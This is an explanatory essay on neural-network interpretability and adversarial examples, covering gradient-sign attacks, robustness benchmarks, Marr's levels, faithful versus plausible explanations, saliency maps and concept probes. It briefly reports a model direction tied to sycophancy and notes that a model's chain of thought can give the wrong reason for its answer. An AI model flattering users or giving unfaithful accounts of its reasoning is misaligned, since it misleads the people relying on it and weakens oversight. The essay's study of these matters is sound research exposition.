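# Explaining Machine Reasoning in Human Terms: Interpretability and the Adversarial Gap

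## How a neural network judges an input and how it can be fooled

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, why a neural network gave a particular answer. To train a network to tell a dog from a truck, engineers show it labelled examples and let an automatic procedure adjust millions or billions of numbers until its answers are right. Nobody writes down the rules it uses. Anyone with access can inspect the finished numbers, but doing so explains almost nothing about why the network gave a particular answer.

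An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered so that a machine misjudges it, although people's judgement of it barely changes. The standard case is a photograph with slightly shifted colour values. A person still sees a dog, but the network now labels it a truck, often with high confidence. This shows that the network was relying at least partly on something the person was not looking at.

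### From pixels to a label

A small image classifier can illustrate how a neural network judges an input. CIFAR-10, which researchers have used as a test bed for well over a decade, is a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, dogs, ships and trucks. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. It returns ten scores, one per class. A final formula converts the scores into probabilities, and the network's answer is the most probable class.

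Between input and output, the network computes in layers of simple units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, most commonly one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's activation. The activations at one layer form a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and in the simplest design this vector is the next layer's only input. Without the nonlinear function, each output would be a weighted sum of the inputs, however many layers the network had.

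The weights start out random. Training compares the network's answer on a labelled picture with the right one and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. Training adjusts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process over many pictures. This process doesn't check whether the network labels a dog correctly for reasons a person would recognise.

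The same calculation can also show how the loss would change if any one of the input picture's 3,072 colour values rose slightly. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture, the reverse of what happens in training.

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, is built from the same parts, arranged differently. Its input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a vector. The layers also pass information between positions, so the activations at one word can depend on the words before it. The output is a probability, for every token in the vocabulary, that it comes next. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A language model therefore makes hundreds of judgements in a row, each based partly on its own earlier output, whereas an image classifier makes only one. Text also can't be changed as finely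 as an image. A colour value can change by one part in 255, but changing a word means turning it into another word. This is one reason why the cleanest definitions in this field come from work on images.

### Ablation and steering

Recording activations shows what goes along with an answer. To find out what the answer depends on, researchers have to interfere.

Ablation means removing part of a network, or of its activations, to see what stops working. In a simple version, the researcher sets one unit's activation to zero for every picture and measures accuracy again. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) applies the technique to single units in image classifiers, to measure how much each contributes to accuracy and to test which characteristics of a unit predict its contribution. If removing a unit made the network much worse at recognizing dogs but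 no worse at recognizing ships, that would be decent evidence that the unit helps it recognize dogs.

Steering means adding a direction to the activations to see how the output changes. A direction is a list of numbers, one for each unit in a layer, and the researcher adds some multiple of it while the network runs. The simplest direction raises only one unit. Changing single units can have effects that are surprisingly easy to interpret. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) showed that a person could alter the trees and doors in a machine-generated picture by manipulating units directly, although nobody had taught the network what a tree was.

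Removing part of a network, or adding a large vector to its activations, may put it in a state that no ordinary input would produce. Odd behaviour in that state may not reveal much about how the network normally works.

### What counts as an adversarial example

An attacker intervenes at the other end, on the input. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the usual definition. Take an input x with correct label y, and a perturbation δ, which is a list of changes as long as the input itself. The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example if it meets two conditions:

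the class c with the highest p(c | x + δ) is not y, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In words, the network's answer is now wrong, and the size of the change is no more than a small limit, epsilon. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring size, and a definition must state which norm it uses. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. For CIFAR-10 the customary limit is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value in the picture by up to eight steps. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and under it an attacker can concentrate the whole permitted change in a few pixels.

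This definition doesn't include human judgment. It uses epsilon as a rough substitute for the limits of human eyesight. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose their set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, but said that better notions of it were still needed. The substitute sometimes fails. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found pictures within the 8/255 limit that people mislabel too.

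### The gradient-sign attack

Finding a suitable δ turns out to be easy. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method that needs a single gradient calculation:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ is the set of all the network's weights, and ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient. They raise a colour value by epsilon if a higher value would increase the loss, and lower it by epsilon if a higher value would decrease the loss.

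A linear classifier shows why such tiny steps can matter. Suppose the score for a class is just a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, w · x. Adding δ changes the score by w · δ. To push it up as far as the limit allows, the attacker adds epsilon wherever the weight is positive and subtracts epsilon wherever it is negative, so that every term in the sum helps. If the n weights have an average size of m, ignoring sign, the total shift is ε · m · n. With m = 0.1 and ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, each colour value contributes only about 0.003. There are 3,072 of them, and

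3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255 ≈ 9.6.

If the score is the log-odds of "truck" against "dog", as in logistic regression, a shift of 9.6 would raise the probability of "truck" from 1% to above 99%.

The attack works because its small changes all push the score in the same direction. If all the weights have size 0.1 and a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, the picture changes by exactly as much as in the attack, but the contributions mostly cancel. The score typically moves by about 0.17, which would not change a confident classifier's decision.

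The arithmetic assumes that weights keep their size as inputs grow longer, which training does not guarantee. Still, real linear models fail in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% on attacked ones. Their epsilon was 0.25, which is clearly visible, but people can still read the digits easily because each pixel is essentially either ink or blank.

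Deep networks are not linear, so Goodfellow and colleagues had to argue that they are linear enough to be vulnerable. Their gradient-sign attack does work on deep networks. On CIFAR-10, with an epsilon of 0.1 on their preprocessed pictures, a convolutional network got 87.15% of the altered images wrong and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The evidence is weaker for linearity as the explanation of why networks are vulnerable. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks bend more along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones.

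### Measuring robustness

Ordinary accuracy, or clean accuracy, is the share of test pictures a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly both in their original form and under every allowed perturbation. Salvatore and colleagues describe a standard CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

Nobody can check every allowed perturbation. Each colour value can move up to eight steps in either direction or stay the same, which gives it up to 17 settings. A single photograph therefore has up to 17 to the power of 3,072 possible versions, a number with about 3,780 digits. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they know and count the pictures that the network still classifies correctly. Some of those pictures may have a perturbation that would fool the network but that nobody has found yet. Measured robust accuracy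 is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can only lower it.

A defence's measured accuracy sometimes falls sharply under an attack designed for it. One recent defence fed a classifier noisy copies of each picture at several resolutions and pooled the predictions of several layers. It scored about 62% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced that to 11%. They suspected that the pooling step was masking the gradient the attack needed, so they replaced it with a plain average, attacked that version, and used the resulting pictures against the original defence. They also averaged gradients over many runs to cancel the defence's randomness. The first version of their evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten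 times too large, but the 11% figure comes from the corrected attack.

The case matters for interpretability because part of the defence's appeal was that it seemed to judge images as humans do. When its designers altered a blank image to make the network more likely to label it "cat", cat-like shapes appeared. Many robust networks have this property, but Zhang and colleagues showed that a network can have it and still be very easy to fool.

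### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is to train on attacked pictures. Mądry and colleagues put it as an optimisation problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the allowed change to a given picture that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer part, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average (E means the average over pictures and their labels). The gradient-sign attack is a one-step attempt at the inner problem. Mądry and colleagues used a stronger attack, projected gradient descent, which takes several smaller gradient-sign steps and brings the picture back inside the limit after each one. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and kept reaching nearly the same loss, which suggested that other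 gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mix of clean digits and digits altered by the gradient-sign method. Its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size only lowered the error rate to 86.2%, as expected, because the effects of random changes tend to cancel out. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a network that correctly classified 46% of the harder CIFAR-10 pictures under their strongest attack.

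Robustness has improved since then, but the gains have required a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that running a ten-step attack on every training picture makes each training step take about nine times as much computation. They reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2024, and their extrapolations level off near 90% however much computing power is added. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the field's main leaderboard. The leading CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 99.5% clean accuracy for the best ordinary network. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the limit is tighter, at 4/255, and the leading model has a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80%. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

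The leaderboard omits some results, including those in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), for which Wang, Li and colleagues trained a network with a billion weights on more than a billion images. They reported 71.0% robust and 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet under the same limit. Both RobustBench leaders use a method from *MeanSparse* (2024) that suppresses small variations in the activations of a trained network. In the same paper, an attack tailored to the method lowered the measured robustness of a smaller network, though some of the gain remained. Even if the leading score of 75.28% is taken at face value, the best listed network is wrong on about one CIFAR-10 picture in four under known attacks, including the 6.4% it gets wrong without an attack.

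### Two questions from one paper

The modern study of adversarial examples in deep networks began with a paper that was also about interpretability, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). It reported two odd findings, one of them about single neurons. A popular way to interpret a neuron was to collect the images that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random combinations of neurons, and the images seemed to have just as much in common. This suggested that individual neurons carry meaning no better than random combinations do. Later work has partly reversed this conclusion, and *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* cites evidence that single neurons match meaningful concepts more closely than random combinations do.

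Changes too small to see could also make a network misclassify a picture it had classified correctly. Szegedy and colleagues found such changes by numerical search, and altered photographs of very different things were all classified as "ostrich". The same altered pictures often fooled other networks, including some with a different design or different training data, which suggests that the errors were not caused by a quirk in one network's weights.

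A person asked why a picture shows a dog will point to the ears and the snout. The altered picture still has both, yet the network labels it "ostrich", so its original answer of "dog" cannot have depended on those features alone. Looking for a neuron that represents ears may not explain the answer either, if individual neurons don't have separate meanings. Both problems raise the question of what the network uses to classify a picture and whether a person could understand it.

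## Deciding what counts as an explanation in human terms

To explain why a network labelled a photograph of a dog "ostrich", we first have to decide what counts as an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, require only that it be in terms a human can understand. That could include a map of the pixels that mattered most, a flow chart of the calculation or a sentence about the network's goal.

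### Why people want explanations

Deciding what counts as an explanation is hard partly because people want explanations for different reasons. Someone refused a loan wants to know what to change before applying again. A regulator wants to know whether the decision depended on the applicant's race. A medical researcher may study a model only for hints about what causes a disease, without caring about any single prediction. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) examines goals like these and concludes that interpretability is several distinct ideas. Calling a model interpretable therefore tells us little unless we specify which idea we mean.

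Doshi-Velez and Kim think the goals all arise because designers can't always write down everything they want from a system. A machine that sorts letters by postal code doesn't need to explain its decisions, because engineers understand the task well and can test the machine. A bank that wants to lend fairly may be unable to define fairness precisely enough to test for it, so it asks for reasons that a person can check.

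Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others, presumably because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. The prediction fitted the records, so an accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might have withheld the care that had kept these patients alive.

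The right explanation also depends on who needs it and how soon. A doctor at a bedside has to understand it quickly, while a scientist can spend hours on it. A loan applicant needs the reasons for one decision, but a regulator needs the pattern across thousands. Even a simple model can be hard to understand. Nobody can work through a linear model with thousands of inputs in their head, and individual weights can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes factors such as old age and immune deficiency.

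### Concepts and steps

If a network refuses a loan, an explanation might name the concepts the network used, such as debt and income. It might describe the network's steps, such as dividing monthly debt payments by monthly income and refusing anyone above 40%. It might attribute a judgement and a goal to the network, saying that it judged the applicant likely to default and aims to avoid defaults. Or the network might write its own explanation. All four kinds of explanation are "in human terms", and researchers have pursued each of them.

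The most familiar approach is to name concepts. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activations of a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that became active when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it. When they amplified that direction, the model's responses kept returning to the bridge. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers calls this approach conceptual interpretability and says it leaves out too much. He points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Researchers can also choose names that overstate what they have found. The Anthropic researchers found another direction that was active when the model was being sycophantic, but a system can flatter people without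 having any concept of flattery.

Describing the steps means recovering the algorithm that the network runs. Chris Olah, one of the founders of this line of work, has compared this to reverse engineering. A useful description has to leave out most of the detail, so a full list of the weights isn't enough. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) compare such a list to the map of every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, which has not enabled biologists to explain the worm. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the explanations that researchers have obtained so far as partial and covering processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities.

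### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied human and machine vision, provided the usual guide to what such a description can leave out. Marr (1982) argued that people need to understand any information-processing device at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

The computational level covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds because addition is the operation that satisfies the rules shoppers expect a bill to follow. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't matter, and returning an item should cancel its price. The algorithmic level covers how the device does it, including how it represents numbers. It might use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. The implementation level covers the physical parts, such as wires and transistors.

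Two systems can match at one level and differ at another. A child who adds on paper and carries the digits may be using the same algorithm as a cash register, on different hardware. Two systems can also give the same answers by different methods. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with the task of choosing the option with the highest expected value. One method calculates each option's average payoff. A shortcut picks the option whose most likely outcome is best. Given a choice between a certain £8 and a gamble that pays £10 with probability 0.6 and £9 otherwise, both methods select the gamble, which is worth £9.60 on average. If the £9 becomes zero, the gamble is worth only £6 on average, so the first method switches to the certain £8, while the shortcut still selects the gamble.

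An observer who had seen only the first choice couldn't have told the two methods apart. Marr thought that we could discover which algorithm a system uses by pushing it to its limits, because different algorithms tend to fail there in very different ways. Adversarial examples do this to image classifiers, and they expose differences from human vision that don't show up with ordinary photographs. High accuracy is evidence that a network computes roughly the right function on ordinary pictures, but it is weak evidence that the network recognises a dog the way a person does.

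Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, show that an explanation at the computational level can be informative without looking inside the network. Engineers train language models to predict the next token, which suggests that the models will do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter. As expected, GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. The training objective explains this pattern of errors, but not what procedure GPT-4 used to count.

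Writers disagree about where the levels fall in a neural network. Ku and colleagues put artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a scheme that puts the network's architecture at the algorithmic level and reserves implementation for software and chips. The first division is more useful for interpretability because it allows a description more specific than "it predicts the next word" and shorter than a list of weights. Anyone who proposes such a description still has to show that the units carry it out, which is the purpose of a method called causal abstraction.

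### Beliefs, goals and inferences

People mostly explain one another by their beliefs and desires. Chalmers argues for explaining AI systems in a similar way, which he calls propositional interpretability. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside", and a propositional attitude is a stance towards it, such as believing it, wanting it or giving it a probability of one half. The stance can matter as much as the content. For example, a lending system might represent that banks often deny loans to a certain group, which may be accurate as part of its model of the world, but the system is discriminating if this is its goal.

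Chalmers proposes a problem he calls thought logging, which is to build a second system that takes in the facts about a network's computation and outputs a running list of the network's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with probability 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. No log could be complete, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. The log would therefore have to be limited to attitudes that are active at the time, or to the most important ones. Ideally, Chalmers would also have the log show which attitudes led to which others, so that a reader could follow the network's inferences.

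Philosophers explored a similar idea in the 1970s. Donald Davidson described a "radical interpreter", who has to work out what a speaker means and believes from observable behaviour, with no prior knowledge of either. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter more information. Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles, and has to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from those facts.

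Lewis proposed six principles to constrain the answer. Under the rationalization principle, the beliefs and desires ascribed to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. Under the principle of charity, they should be roughly the ones we would have in his place, allowing for his evidence and training. Lewis was asking what makes it true that Karl believes something, and didn't intend the puzzle as a practical task. No real interpreter has all the physical facts about a person, but Chalmers points out that researchers have nearly all the computational facts about a neural network, so people can actually attempt the puzzle for AI.

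An interpreter may find more than one way to explain what a speaker says. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives Davidson's example of a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". The interpreter can say that the speaker means green by "blue" and has a true belief, or that the speaker means blue and has a false one. Davidson thought that no fact settles which is right, and that this was no worse than having two temperature scales.

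The same choice arises with the altered photograph of a dog that a network labels "truck". The network may wrongly represent the picture as showing a truck. Or its label "truck" may stand for some pattern that real trucks and the altered picture share, in which case the network has applied its own category correctly. The labels alone are consistent with either reading.

Access to the network's internals should help. According to Chalmers, philosophers who study how mental states get their content look mainly at a state's usual causes and its effects. Recording activations gives evidence about the causes, while ablation and steering give evidence about the effects. Chalmers discusses a 2023 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues that combined both kinds of evidence. They trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the position of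 the tiles from its activations. When they altered the activations so that a black tile read as white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

That is good evidence that the network keeps track of the board. But training a probe requires knowing in advance which propositions are true, which is easy in Othello and hard almost everywhere else. Each proposition also needs its own probe. In early 2025, Chalmers saw no obvious way to extend the method from belief-like states to goals, which matter at least as much for safety.

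### The machine's own account

A language model can also supply the explanation itself. Many models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before an answer. Chalmers notes that this text needs no decoding because it already consists of sentences. It may even mention goals and probabilities. Language also lets researchers state a hypothesis about a model as loosely or as precisely as their knowledge allows, an advantage that *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) calls "productive vagueness."

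When people think out loud, they often give some insight into their reasoning, and the hope is that a model's chain of thought does the same. Chalmers lists serious limits: the text can give the wrong reason for the model's answer, it probably leaves out a lot, and the approach doesn't work for systems that don't reason in writing. People's own explanations aren't obviously better. Lipton remarks that people may make a decision by one process and explain it by another.

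### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers had often conflated. A faithful explanation accurately describes what produced the output, while a plausible explanation is convincing to people.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Suppose that, by chance, the people in a bank's records who filled in the loan form in capital letters repaid their loans less often. A network trained on these records learns to refuse everyone who uses capitals and to ignore everything else. The bank trains a second network to write explanations in the style of its loan officers, and for one refused applicant it writes, "Your debts are too high for your income." This is plausible, and might even be a good reason to refuse the loan, but it isn't faithful, because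 halving the debts on the form wouldn't change the decision, whereas retyping the form in lower case would get the loan approved. The faithful explanation is "You typed in capital letters", which most applicants would take for a mistake.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement shouldn't play any part in assessing whether an explanation is faithful to a model's reasoning, because a person who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also warn against treating an explanation's usefulness as evidence that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly behind each answer, but picks random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with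 the model's reasoning.

A convincing but false explanation can be worse than none. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who relies on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation that comes with it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and calls its pursuit an ethical issue. Lipton raises a similar concern about explanations that developers optimise to please people. A company that trains its system to give explanations users rate highly is training for plausibility, and may get faithfulness only by luck.

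No explanation short enough to read can be perfectly faithful, because it omits something and so won't match the network's behavior on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks or regions of input. This matters a great deal for adversarial examples, because an explanation could hold for almost every ordinary photograph and fail for pictures that look identical to them.

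### Concepts that people have no word for

A network might represent things for which people have no word. Hewitt and colleagues assume that humans and machines divide up the world differently. In their view, some concepts belong only to people and some only to machines, and they expect that even concepts that seem shared would differ on close inspection.

Hewitt and colleagues' best-known example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert players, and AlphaGo won the game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move may have come from a general pattern that no human player had thought of and that people have yet to understand. A more ordinary example is a unit that OpenAI found in a language model in 2017. OpenAI named it the "sentiment neuron" because its activation tracked fairly well whether a text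 was positive or negative. People can easily assume from the name that the unit responds to what they mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would use a new word for what the unit responds to, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has worked out.

They also tried to create such a word. They had Gemma, a Google language model, score several of its own answers to each request. They then added a new token to its vocabulary, written here as "good", and trained only that token's vector so that asking for a "good" answer favoured the answers Gemma scored highly. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to its answers when asked for extremely "good" ones, against 3.2 when asked for extremely "not good" ones. When asked for an extremely "not good" tiramisu recipe, the model refused, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. This reveals something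 about Gemma's standard of quality, but the difference in scores is modest and people could have described the finding in ordinary English.

One reply is that the gap will close by itself. Hewitt and colleagues, who oppose this view, describe it as the claim that larger models trained on more data share more and more with us, and that scale will eventually remove the remaining differences. Some convergence is reasonable to expect in networks trained on human data, because people's writing reflects the distinctions they draw, and a network that tracks those distinctions will predict the writing better. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's probability judgements broke the rules of probability in some of the same systematic ways as people's do. Researchers have even found activity in chess engines that corresponds to human ideas such as king safety. One of these engines, AlphaZero, learned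 by playing against itself, without data from human games.

However, similar behaviour doesn't establish similar concepts, since different methods can produce the same answers, as Marr pointed out. Image classifiers learn from human labels but are still easy to fool. The altered pictures that Szegedy and colleagues made often fooled several networks, so networks may well learn something in common that people don't share. Hewitt and colleagues cite such adversarial examples as a difference between machines and people that scale is unlikely to remove.

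They also argue, less convincingly, that superhuman systems will widen the gap. A pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than any person, yet it can use a method children learn at school. Greater ability may come from unfamiliar concepts, but it may also come from speed, memory or freedom from careless mistakes. Even when the concepts are new, people can sometimes learn them, as four top chess grandmasters did with concepts researchers extracted from AlphaZero.

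Hewitt and colleagues concede that any machine concept might be describable at length in existing words, but they argue that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine. People would struggle to talk about buildings, they say, without the word "house". This is a good argument for inventing words, but it doesn't show that machine concepts are beyond human understanding, and the title of their paper suggests a stronger conclusion than the argument supports.

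### The charge of anthropomorphism

It can also be too easy to apply human words to a network. Researchers want to find familiar ideas such as truth or safety inside it, and Hewitt and colleagues warn that this makes them too ready to believe they have. The objection is more serious for the words "believes" and "wants". Some philosophers hold that only a system with a mind can believe anything, and that current AI systems lack minds, or lack the understanding or consciousness that belief requires.

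Chalmers avoids this dispute by weakening the terms. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, but hardly anyone thinks it has a mind. If "goal" and "model of the world" mean no more than this, AI systems can have both, and whether they also have real beliefs and desires becomes a separate question.

This answers the objection about minds, but a practical objection remains, which is that human words lead us to expect human behaviour. If a person wants a room to be warmer and the heating fails, we expect them to close the window or fetch a jumper, but a thermostat will do neither. An observer who finds that a network has a goal in the thermostat's sense therefore needs an experiment to learn whether it will try another route when the first is blocked.

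The principle of charity adds to the risk, because an interpreter who follows it starts by assuming that the other party is like us. Lewis allows for different training, which helps in theory, but it is hard to say what a person would believe after learning about the world only from labelled pictures 32 pixels wide.

Chalmers accepts that the psychology of AI systems may be very unlike ours. He expects at least one principle to carry over, because it is part of what words like "goal" mean: a system with a goal tends to do what, according to its own model of the world, will achieve that goal. We can therefore test the claim that a system has a particular goal. Banning talk of beliefs and goals would also rule out useful explanations. A complete account of a chess program's arithmetic would predict every move, but no person could follow it, and it would leave out the fact that the program is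 trying to protect its king. Talk of beliefs and goals is reasonable as long as whoever uses it states what it predicts and checks those predictions.

### Questions to ask of any explanation

A reader can ask these questions about any explanation of a network's judgement, such as the claim that the network labelled a photograph "dog" because of the ears and the snout.

1. What is it meant to explain, and for whom? The claim could concern this one photograph or dogs in general. It names concepts and leaves out the steps that lead from them to the label.
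2. Can a person use it to predict the network's answers, including the wrong ones? Doshi-Velez and Kim call this forward simulation. The claim about the ears and the snout fails this test on the altered photograph.
3. Can a person use it to work out what would change the answer? If the explanation is right, covering the ears and the snout should matter far more than covering the grass. Somebody then has to make the change and run the network, because an explanation that only sounds right will also produce confident predictions.
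4. On which inputs does it hold? It may work for ordinary photographs and fail for slightly altered ones. In that case it is still useful for sorting holiday pictures, but not for a system that someone has a motive to fool.
5. Do its words mean the same for the network as for the reader? A unit that responds to ears may also respond to some texture that people would never call an ear.
6. Would it have looked just as convincing if it were false? A person asked to guess the network's reasons, without any access to the network, would probably have said "the ears and the snout" too.

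## Finding the concepts a network uses

To check the claim that a network labelled a photograph "dog" because of the ears and the snout, researchers have to find out whether anything inside the network corresponds to those two concepts. They have several tools for this, and the right one depends mostly on whether they already have a concept in mind. If they suspect that a network relies on stripes, they can test for stripes, but if they have no idea what it relies on, they need a tool that finds candidate concepts.

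### Saliency maps

The simplest tool, a saliency map, marks the pixels to which a network's answer is most sensitive, without involving concepts. Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman described the basic version in 2013. They computed how fast the score for a class would change with each colour value, ignored the sign, and kept the largest of the three values at each pixel. The resulting map shows nearly the same gradient that an attacker uses.

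A map of this kind is most useful when it highlights something that should be irrelevant. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. A related method, which hides patches of a picture and records how the score changes, highlighted the snow. Before seeing these results, 12 of 27 people with some training in machine learning mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, and 25 did afterwards.

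A map is much less informative when it highlights the right place. A bright patch over a dog's head could mean that the network responds to ears, to the texture of fur or to the contrast between a dark head and a pale wall. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues tested how well people read such maps. They trained classifiers on photographs with captions printed on them, then established whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. People who looked at the saliency maps correctly identified which of the two the network relied on 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

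### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues proposed an alternative for people who can provide examples of a concept. To test whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs, runs them through the network and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The linear classifier's boundary is a flat surface, and the concept activation vector, v, is the unit vector perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the striped side.

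The next step is to ask whether moving in that direction changes the answer. Let a be the layer's activations for a photograph x, and let h be the rest of the network, from that layer to the score for "zebra". The sensitivity of the score to stripes is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (t → 0) of [h(a + t·v) − h(a)] / t = ∇h(a) · v.

This is steering by a vanishingly small amount. Suppose the layer has only three units, the stripes direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), and for one photograph the gradient of the zebra score is (2, −1, 0.5). Then

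S(x) = 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6,

so adding 0.1 of the stripes direction would raise the zebra score by about 0.16.

One photograph proves little about zebras in general, so Kim and colleagues define a score for the whole class:

score = (zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra photographs tested).

If five photographs have sensitivities of 1.6, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4, the score is 0.8 because four of the five are positive. The score ignores size, so the 0.1 counts as much as the 1.6. A high score means stripes consistently push the answer towards "zebra", but the push could be weak.

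Any direction gets a score, even one fitted to unrelated photographs. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random sets, typically 500 times, and discard a concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

They also tried the method on a network that graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina and often rated mild cases as moderate. A sign that doctors associate with moderate disease also had a fairly high score for the mild grade. An eye doctor who saw this wanted to reduce the weight the network gave that sign. A saliency map might have shown the doctor where in the eye to look, but not which sign was causing the problem.

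### What a probe can prove

The first half of this method is a probe, like the ones that read the Othello board. If a probe detects stripes accurately, that layer contains information about stripes in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, but this doesn't show that the network uses the information. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained language models on data in which a property such as verb tense could not help with the task, and probes could still detect the property.

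A powerful probe may also learn the task by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang demonstrated this in 2019 by giving every word in a vocabulary an arbitrary label and training probes to predict it from a language model's activations. A probe with a hidden layer got about 93% of these labels right, compared with 97% for parts of speech. A linear probe did equally well on parts of speech but got only 71% of the arbitrary labels right, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. But if a linear probe fails, the information may still be in another layer, or in a form that no weighted sum can read.

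The directional derivative gives stronger evidence than a probe because it measures an effect on the output. But it measures only the effect of a tiny step, and the direction depends on the photographs used to find it. If most of the striped examples show fabric, the vector will point partly towards fabric. Ablation or a larger steering experiment gives stronger evidence still. Random controls also matter, since probes and several other tools can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*).

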